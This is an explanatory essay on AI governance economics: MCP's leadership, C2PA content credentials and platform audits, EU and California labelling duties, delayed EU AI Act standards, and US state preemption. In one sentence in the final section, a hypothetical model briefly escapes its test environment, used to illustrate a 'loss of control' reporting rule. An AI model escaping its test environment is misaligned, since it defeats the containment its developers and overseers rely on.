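Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but very few people decide whether to accept it. The two lead maintainers hold their posts for life, and only they may propose changes to the project's governance. Bucknall and colleagues found no procedure for contributors to remove them. They contrast MCP with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet protocols. A committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints the task force's leaders for fixed terms, and twenty participants can start proceedings to remove a leader. Other Linux Foundation projects also have more checks than MCP. Contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, elect its steering committee to two-year terms.

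A formally open process does not always spread power widely. Companies pay many of the internet body's participants, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards in the 2010s. A small leadership can also move faster. In the 1980s, the internet's protocols competed with a rival set that formal standards committees had designed and governments had endorsed. The rival protocols became so complicated that few could implement them, and they lost. But this supports testing working software early more than it supports keeping leaders in office for life, because the winning side had an open process.

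Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could use these powers to favour their employer's products or block a feature that would help a competitor, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. In theory, unhappy users could copy MCP and develop it separately, as they could in 2025. But a copy would need large backers, and the most likely ones already sit on the foundation's board. Rivals such as OpenAI and Google have a strong interest in stopping Anthropic from shaping the protocol in its own favour, and they have the engineers to notice if it tries. Developers of small servers and members of the public whose data passes through those servers have the least protection, because neither group has a seat on the board.

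For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto new projects, charter changes and any increase in the number of platinum seats. If that period runs from the launch, it will end in December 2028. The lead maintainers' appointments have no end date.

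## Labels that show where images and videos came from

Labels that record the origin of an image or video have spread more slowly than MCP. An AI firm or camera maker has to attach the label and a social media platform has to show it, and neither gains much until the other acts. MCP, by contrast, was useful to its first adopters straight away because Anthropic had built both sides of the first connections.

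The main labelling standard is Content Credentials. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations began developing it in 2021, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees it. Provenance means where a file came from and how it has changed since. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the coalition has hundreds of members, including Intel, Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI. TikTok, already a member, joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

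### What the signature covers

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how the label works. The device or program that makes a file writes statements about it, called assertions, such as which AI model generated a video. It gathers these into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is usually stored inside the file.

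The manifest also contains a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing the picture changes the fingerprint, so a forger can't simply copy the manifest from a real news photograph into a fake one. C2PA calls this link between the manifest and the file a hard binding.

To check a credential, a viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then tests the signature and looks up whose key produced it. If the signer added a trusted time stamp, the check still works after the key has expired. A valid result shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them, but not that they are true. For example, someone who uses a camera that issues credentials to photograph a fake picture on a screen will get a valid credential. The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

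If a platform strips out the manifest, the remaining file shows no sign that it ever had a credential. As TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains, C2PA makes tampering evident but cannot stop anyone from removing the data. A signer can prepare by adding an invisible watermark to the picture or storing an approximate fingerprint based on how the picture looks. Software can then use either one to find a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere, but only if somebody maintains that store and the viewer's software can find it.

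Keeping the data also takes some effort. A platform that compresses an uploaded video changes the file, so the old fingerprint no longer matches and the platform has to sign a new manifest that records the change. C2PA warns in its guidance that creating a manifest "is not a lightweight operation" and recommends doing it as rarely as possible, which is hard to do for a platform that processes a constant stream of uploads.

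### Signers and platforms

Economists would call this a two-sided network because it serves two groups, and each gains more when more of the other takes part. Suppose signing costs an AI firm or camera maker 2 and is worth 5 if every platform displays credentials, 2.5 if half do, and so on. Displaying credentials costs a platform 3 and is worth 5 if every AI firm and camera maker signs, and proportionally less if fewer do.

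| Share of the other side expected to take part | Signer's net gain | Platform's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −3 |
| 30% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 |

A signer joins only if it expects more than 40% of platforms to display credentials, and a platform joins only if it expects more than 60% of signers to take part. As with the ten firms choosing between standards A and B, the outcome depends on what everyone expects, and both zero and full adoption are stable. If 10% of each group took part, they would drop out, and if 90% did, the rest would join. If 50% of each group took part, signers would want to join and platforms would want to leave, so the outcome would depend on which group moved faster.

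A law could get both sides of the network to adopt credentials by compelling only one. If every platform had to display credentials, each signer would gain 3 by signing, so all of them would sign. Each platform would then gain 2 from displaying credentials and would keep displaying them even if legislators repealed the law.

But platforms may value labels less than this. Many of the people who benefit from a label, such as voters whom a fake video would have misled, pay the platform nothing for it. If full signing were worth only 2 to a platform, the platform would lose 1 by displaying credentials even if every firm signed. The problem would then be closer to free riding than to coordination, and the law would have to stay in force.

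### What the audits found

In October 2025, the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. It then posted the video on eight social platforms with their default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that anything was unusual. Its notice was in a description they had to click to see, and it did not mention AI.

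The test used only one clip and went beyond what some of the companies had promised. Meta and Pinterest had said they would label AI images but had not promised to do the same for video, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with C2PA. But TikTok and LinkedIn had both said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

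The publication repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

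Some of the remaining failures began with the AI firms. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta did not seem to attach credentials to content made on its meta.ai site, so other platforms had none to read. A platform that labelled everything from two of the three toolmakers and nothing from the third would score 67% on a sample split evenly among the three. That may explain the top scores, although Indicator found that the upload device also made a difference.

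The results for Google and Meta are hard to explain as a coordination problem. Each owns both AI tools and a large platform, so neither has to guess whether the other side will take part. Yet both regularly failed to label content from their own tools in the first audit. Meta's Instagram came last in the second, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". The technical work may be harder than it looks, but several platforms improved within five months. It seems more likely that labels are worth too little to platforms, as in the second version of the example.

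AI firms have signed their content more readily than the example predicts. OpenAI put credentials on videos from the Sora app when almost no platform displayed them. OpenAI and Google had promised the Biden administration that they would develop such systems, so signing probably had some political value whether or not platforms displayed the credentials.

### Europe's duty on AI firms

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires firms that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce, so that software can detect them as artificial. The European Commission says the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed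 the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves room for disagreement about how to mark content, so on 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting more than 187 participants. The code was ready before the duties began, while Europe's technical standards for other parts of the Act are running late. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, signatories can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow the code, which makes compliance more predictable.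 This works as a selective incentive to sign, because firms that don't must find their own way to show that they comply. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point anyway (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

Article 50 does not require a platform that only carries other people's uploads to keep the mark or show it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat may learn nothing from the mark. Europe has thus required AI firms, but not these platforms, to take part in labelling. That could be enough to bring the platforms in if they are waiting for more signed content, but not if labels are worth too little to them even at full adoption.

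### California's duties on both sides

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and planned to begin enforcing it in January 2026. An amendment in 2025 moved the start to 2 August 2026 and extended the Act beyond AI firms. According to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), the state chose that date to match Europe's. The timetable below reflects two more amendments, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026.

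| Start | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026, revised 30 September 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads them |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not distribute systems that break the disclosure rules |
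| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and sound recorders | Embed disclosures by default in new devices |

The first September amendment, Senate Bill 1000, took effect immediately. Its text, in CalMatters' legislative database (2026), requires each hidden disclosure to identify the provider, the AI system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must also include a unique identifier and be extremely difficult to remove. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act previously applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold. The amendment also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, so viewers now depend even more on what platforms choose, or are required, to show.

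The second amendment, Assembly Bill 2713, revised the platforms' duties. Its text, also published by CalMatters, covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at once. These platforms must show whether a file's provenance data identify it as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a device. They must name the system or device and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip the data if keeping them is technically feasible. The Washington Post found that all eight platforms stripped the data.

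California's Act does not name C2PA. It requires platforms to handle only data that fit "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. This lets the industry replace C2PA without a new law, but for now it favours whichever standard already has the most support. Platforms would not have to display any origin data from an AI firm that relied only on a private watermark nobody else could read.

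The penalty may be too small to change the largest companies' behaviour. The Act sets it at $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. That could ruin a small developer, but a large platform might pay it if displaying labels cost more. The total could be higher, because a court might count several violations on the same day and a company that lost would also have to pay the other side's legal costs.

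Both Indicator audits took place before any of these duties began, and the platforms' duties are a few weeks away. Early results for the AI firms' own checking tools are poor. On 12 August 2026, ten days after California's first duties took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### Does a missing label mean anything?

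The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the 2025 amendment, predicted that the combined duties would let people sort content on a large scale as "either authentic or artificial". Many files will fit neither category because they will have no credential, whether they come from old cameras or from AI tools that add no mark. At the time of the Washington Post's test, even OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor credentials.

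If 200 of 1,000 videos on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, about 133 remain among the 933 unlabelled videos. A video without a label then has about a 14% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for all videos on the platform. If the platform labels 90% of the AI-generated videos, 20 remain among 820 unlabelled videos, and the chance falls to about 2%.

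But those 20 unlabelled videos are unlikely to be random. People who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark or remove the mark before uploading. If they made all 20, the labels would be on 180 harmless videos and none of the dangerous ones. Viewers who had learned to rely on labels might even find the 20 more convincing than they would if no videos were labelled. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applies here, because one good tool that adds no mark is enough for anybody who wants to avoid a label.

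California has tried to close part of this gap. From January 2027, sites that host AI models for download must not distribute systems that break the state's disclosure rules, according to AGORA's summary of the *California AI Transparency Act*. But the state cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and it will struggle to control sites abroad.

Some supporters of C2PA therefore put more weight on vouching for authentic material than on catching fakes. The Japanese journalist Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes this change of purpose and the Ukrainian public broadcaster's experience with wartime disinformation. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that the British government is trying out credentials on some of its own material. Someone who forges a ministerial statement cannot give it the government's signature.

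This use avoids the main weakness of AI labels because it doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation. It also needs fewer participants. A broadcaster can sign its footage and offer a checking tool on its website, which would help journalists and careful viewers even if no other broadcaster did the same. Viewers on social media would still need platforms to preserve the credentials.

Footage from strangers is harder to authenticate. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Sony cameras can already sign what they record, according to the marketing firm Make Influence, but most witnesses will have other devices for years. California's 2028 requirement applies only to new devices. If people come to expect credentials, they may dismiss genuine footage that lacks them. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, described this to the Washington Post as a "potential dystopia" in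 which people distrust everything until someone proves it real.

A witness may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. California's rules separate information about the device from information about its owner, and do not require platforms to keep or show personal details. A credential could therefore confirm that a particular model of phone recorded a video without revealing who was holding it. That would help show the video was not AI-generated, but viewers would still need other evidence of where the witness was and what happened outside the frame.

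## Europe's late technical standards for its AI law

The EU promised firms that sell AI for hiring, lending or surgery technical standards that would give them a legal advantage if they followed them. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but only one had taken effect by December 2026. Firms that mark AI-generated content had a European code of practice before their duties began, though a code is weaker than these standards.

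### What the law leaves to engineers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of face images from the internet. The next level covers high-risk systems, which could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are in this class because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, and others because they have a listed use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Lower-risk systems have a few disclosure duties or none, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate rules.

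The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make their systems accurate and secure. But it sets no figure for how accurate a CV-sorting program must be and no method for testing it. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies working out the technical detail.

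The European Commission described the procedure for producing these standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies for a standard, and their experts write it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity, so regulators presume that a firm following it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

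Following the standard is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software. Without a standard, it spends €200,000 working out and documenting how to comply, and it faces a 20% chance that a regulator will disagree and order changes costing €500,000. Its expected cost is €300,000. With a standard, the work costs €120,000 and the chance of such a disagreement falls to 2%, so the expected cost is €130,000. The presumption of conformity is therefore worth €170,000 to this company and €170 million to a thousand companies like it. The free-rider problem arises again because each company gets this benefit whether or not it helped write the standard.

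Companies that sell face recognition systems would gain more from harmonised standards, because the Act lets them assess their own products if they apply the standards in full. Otherwise they must pay an outside assessor.

A standard also has some qualities of a network good. If most firms follow the same one, auditors, insurers and corporate customers need to learn only one set of tests, and a supplier can show all of them the same file.

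### The timetable

The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Two standards bodies set up a joint committee on AI |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
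| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and allows until August |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council postpone the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to assign responsibility, check its work and correct mistakes. The two standards bodies approved it in June 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Publication alone did not create a presumption of conformity, which required the Commission to cite the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission has since done so through Implementing Decision 2026/2274,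 and the standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The Commission's 2023 request covered ten subjects, according to The European Files, and EN 18286 deals with one of them, quality management. A company that follows it must still work out how to show that its data are suitable or that its system is accurate. Even for quality management, the legal protection may be narrower than it appears, because the Commission's 2025 request described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

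Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. With the standards unfinished, the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

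The preamble to the Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. This criticism is fair with regard to the standards, because changing the date does not complete them.

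Fixed dates improved on the Commission's first plan. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed to start the duties some months after it declared that standards or other help were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That would have given companies that wanted to delay the duties a reason to slow the committee writing the standards. With fixed dates, stalling the committee doesn't delay the duties, and it leaves a company with less guidance when they begin.

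### Who writes the standards and who pays them

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, accepted the Commission's request. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The national bodies nominate experts to the joint committee on AI, JTC 21, who write drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then vote on the drafts.

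Seven European Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they do not write the drafts and have no vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that existed at the time. The Commission expects this early checking to prevent a problem it has had with other laws, where outside consultants often found faults in standards serious enough to block their citation.

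The experts' employers generally cover their time and travel, because CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and this largely determines who can take part. Suppose that following the committee properly costs €40,000 a year, or €140,000 over three and a half years. The company with the CV-sorting software would gain €170,000 from a complete set of standards, but it stays away because it would gain this without sending anyone, and one more expert would hardly change the chance that the committee finishes. A corporation with forty high-risk products has more reason to attend, because it would save €2 million if its expert could get one clause worded so that each product costs €50,000 less to adapt.

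Influence over the wording is therefore the selective incentive that persuades experts to take part, much as committee seats attract the largest members of the foundation behind MCP. Small firms avoid the cost of writing the standards but may end up with rules that suit companies with large compliance departments.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominate the work. Its count does not prove this, because the 55% includes small companies and consultants, who may work for anyone. But outsiders have no good way to check the claim. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them.

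In a letter of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) answered that societal organisations take part "much more than for other product safety regulations". It named five, including the consumer body ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC and the children's rights group 5Rights. The EU pays some of the costs of standards work for ANEC, ETUC and a body that represents small firms. ANEC helped with the quality management standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies can vote. An organisation with two or three people working on standards also can't follow several working groups at once. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, Europe's main consumer federation, asked governments to let civil society groups take part free of charge and to remove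 the other barriers to their participation.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that point. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission cannot simply order two private associations to publish their minutes. It has some leverage, though, because it writes the requests for standards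 and decides whether to cite the results.

### Why the standards are late

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe offered one explanation for why such committees are slow. In his model, all members would gain from a common standard, but they must reach a consensus, and each has a private interest in which version the committee picks. Agreement takes longer when those private interests are larger.

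For example, two firms might support rival drafts. Each further meeting costs each firm 1, and each firm sees a one-in-four chance that the other will concede at the next meeting. If winning is worth 2, the expected gain from another meeting is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so it is better to concede. If winning is worth 20, the expected gain is 5 and both firms hold out, though everyone else may need the standard just as badly in either case.

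Simcoe tested the idea on the Internet Engineering Task Force. Between 1993 and 2003, the internet went from a research network to a major business, and the task force took longer and longer to finish its standards. It also publishes informational documents that don't set standards, so firms have much less reason to fight over them. Simcoe found that standards took longer when companies participated more heavily, but the informational documents did not. This is good evidence, because more complicated technology or overworked editors should have slowed down both.

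JTC 21 also works by consensus with a lot of money at stake, but its members disagree about different things. Internet companies fought over whose technology would become the standard, and until they agreed, none of them had a finished standard to sell products with. Companies in JTC 21 probably care most about how demanding the rules are, and a company that dislikes the rules may be happy to wait. High stakes could therefore slow an AI standards committee even more than Simcoe's model implies. No public evidence shows that any member of JTC 21 has stalled on purpose.

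Explanations other than conflict of interest account for much of the delay. One is that the deadline was unrealistic. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but it gave JTC 21 less than two. EN 18286 took legal effect less than three and a half years after the request and a little over five years after the committee was set up, both shorter than the average.

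The Commission also requested the standards before the law's requirements were settled, fourteen months before the EU published the Act, and had to revise the request to match the final text. The revised version arrived in June 2025, two months after the first deadline had passed. This largely explains why the committee missed that deadline, but not why most of the standards were still unfinished at the end of 2026.

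The novelty of the work better explains the later delay. Product standards typically cover things engineers can measure, such as how much nickel a metal fastening releases, but a standard for CV-sorting software has to address discrimination, and people disagree about what to measure and how much to tolerate. In its January 2025 letter, the European Commission conceded that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". The standards are also harder to write because general requirements on accuracy or human oversight have to suit both a surgical robot and a program that marks exams.

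The one finished standard, on quality management, fits all three explanations for the delays. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, so novelty would have slowed it less than the others. It requires similar procedures in every industry, so the range of industries covered would also have been less of an obstacle. And it gives no firm's technology much of an advantage, so Simcoe's model would also predict that it finished early. A proper test would compare the progress of each draft with the interests of the people who worked on it. Simcoe could do this because the internet body keeps public archives of its discussions, but JTC 21's minutes and membership are not public. Commercial conflict is therefore a plausible cause of the later delays, but there is less evidence for it than for blaming the original timetable.

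The standards bodies have acted as if reaching agreement was at least part of the problem. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025 their technical board tried to help JTC 21 deliver by postponing some proposals for new projects, although it accepted that they met a market need. The board also gave six of the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts who were already active, and allowed publication without a second vote if the first one went well. Small groups can agree faster, but the people they leave out are likely to be those who already had trouble attending.

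### Paying to read a standard

National standards bodies sell the standards that their experts write without pay. DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. If each of the ten subjects in the Commission's request led to one standard at that price, the full set would cost about €1,500. That is a small sum for a company that sells high-risk AI, but it might well deter a student, a journalist or somebody rejected by a CV-sorting program.

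As with the members-only test suite, any price shuts out people who would cost almost nothing to serve. But the standards body also needs an income. If 4,000 buyers pay €150 each for a standard, they contribute €600,000 towards the staff who organise meetings, edit drafts and arrange translations. None of it goes to the people who write the standard. Free publication might attract 20,000 readers but would bring in no money. The fee therefore turns a potential public good into a club good.

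Standards bodies face the same dilemma as other publishers, but harmonised standards have legal effect. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that these standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. On 5 March 2024, the Court annulled the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and others.

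The Court ruled on access to documents and left open whether anyone can own the copyright in a harmonised standard. That question matters because many European standards reuse text from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, which also depend on sales. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium reported in *Common Specifications* (2025) that the standards bodies had offered no ISO- or IEC-based standards for citation since March 2024, while litigation continued. The ruling in favour of readers thus reduced the number of standards with legal effect, at least for a time. It also made it harder for JTC 21 to save time by adapting international AI standards.

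According to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, concluded from the Court's rulings at a hearing in March 2026 that the standards should be public, free and accessible. The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 would write this into law and create online repositories where anyone could read the standards.

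Free access to the standards would leave a gap in the standards bodies' budgets. Governments could fill it with tax money, a suitable way to fund a public good. The bodies could also charge more to take part in drafting, but that would drive away the small firms and civil society groups that already struggle to attend.

### Substitutes and reform

If a standards committee delivers late, the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications. A firm that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The EU would no longer depend on consensus among private experts, but Commission officials know less than the industry about how these systems work, and their rules might differ from international ones. Kommerskollegium adds that copyright is also a problem for common specifications, and that adopting them before the wider reform could cause fragmentation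 and uncertainty.

Common specifications might be most useful as a threat. If the two firms in the earlier example expected the Commission to impose its own text after the next meeting, they would gain little by winning the argument in the committee and would have no reason to hold out. But JTC 21 has missed two deadlines, and the EU responded by postponing the duties, so companies on the committee may reasonably doubt that the Commission would impose its own text next time.

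The EU has no standards yet for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards. Developers can instead use a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

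The code took about ten months to write, although roughly a thousand participants commented on it. Independent experts drafted it and could settle disagreements themselves, so no company could hold out for its preferred wording. A code also needs the support of far fewer firms, because only a few companies develop the most capable models.

The code was produced faster than the harmonised standards but has less legal force. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to those standards, but only the standards give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing. Signing makes compliance more predictable, as it does with the labelling code. But in court, a developer can't rely on its signature as evidence of compliance the way a firm could rely on a cited standard. This may be one reason Meta felt able to stay out.

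On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 law that governs the whole European standards system. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission expects the changes to cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and define more closely when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. Firms could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while experts finish the full standard. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work, and European and national bodies would have stronger obligations to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

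The interim documents could have helped with the AI Act, because even an incomplete text from JTC 21 would have shown companies what the experts already agreed on, though companies might have had to redo some work when the final version came out. The wider choice of organisations could also help if JTC 21 lacks expertise, but not if its members want different things.

Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and expects open-source communities to benefit from it. SMEunited, an association of small-business organisations, warned in a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to helping with standards that support EU laws. Small firms also have an interest in the many standards that are unrelated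 to legislation but still determine whose products work together.

Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposal. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. At that pace, the reform would become law in late 2029, more than a year after the last high-risk duties are due to begin.

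## Many state AI laws or one American rulebook

The European Union has one AI Act for all 27 members. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its states have been writing their own. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group wants Congress to override such laws, a step called preemption. A federal ceiling would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, while a federal floor would allow it.

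### How a law becomes cheaper to follow

Michael Klausner, an American law professor, argued in a 1995 work on corporate charters, the documents that set out how a company governs itself, that legal terms can have network externalities. If thousands of companies use the same clause, courts interpret it often, lawyers know it well and investors don't need it explained. A company may therefore prefer the common clause to one that would suit it better, much as a firm may stay on standard A because everyone else uses it.

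Rules for AI developers can work the same way. Suppose a state requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a model, and a model briefly escapes its test environment. The developer's lawyers have to guess whether the rule applies. Once a court or regulator decides, every developer subject to the same wording knows the answer. A California ruling doesn't bind a judge in New York, but the judge will probably read it if New York's law uses the same words.

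A shared rulebook also makes audits cheaper. Suppose an auditor spends 12 on learning a rulebook and 1 on each audit. With three clients, it must charge each 5 to cover its costs, but with twelve it can charge 2. Suppose those twelve firms operate in five states. If every state has its own rulebook, each firm pays for five audits at 2 apiece, or 10. If the five states share a rulebook and accept the same audit, each firm pays 2.

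A well-drafted law is also a public good. Any legislature can copy another's text for free, and can first wait to see how it works in practice. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI models in 2024, and the state took another year to pass a milder one, which other states could then copy in weeks. Drafting is close to a best-shot good, since one good statute can serve as a model for fifty legislatures. But the first state has to go through the hearings, the lobbying and the mistakes, so each state has some reason to let another go first.

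### When one state sets the rule for all

Suppose a developer sells the same model throughout the country and one state adopts a strict safety rule. Keeping a separate version for that state would cost 5, and following the strict rule everywhere would cost 3. The developer therefore follows it everywhere, including in the 49 states that haven't adopted it.

The answer changes if the state is small or the product is easy to split:

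| | Cost of a separate version | Cost of following the rule everywhere | Profit lost by leaving the state | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, product hard to split | 5 | 3 | 12 | Follow the rule everywhere |
| Large state, product easy to split | 1 | 3 | 12 | Make a separate version |
| Small state, product hard to split | 5 | 3 | 1 | Leave the state |

The political scientist David Vogel called the first outcome the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide. Both effects occur only when a market is too valuable for companies to leave and making separate versions of a product for different markets is expensive.

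California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) meets both conditions. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. A company is unlikely to train a separate, safer model for Californians, and people in other states can read the framework too. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* therefore called repeating the law in New York "largely redundant", except that it would let New York's attorney general punish violators. This argument is based on what the laws cover and does not show that any developer changed its conduct.

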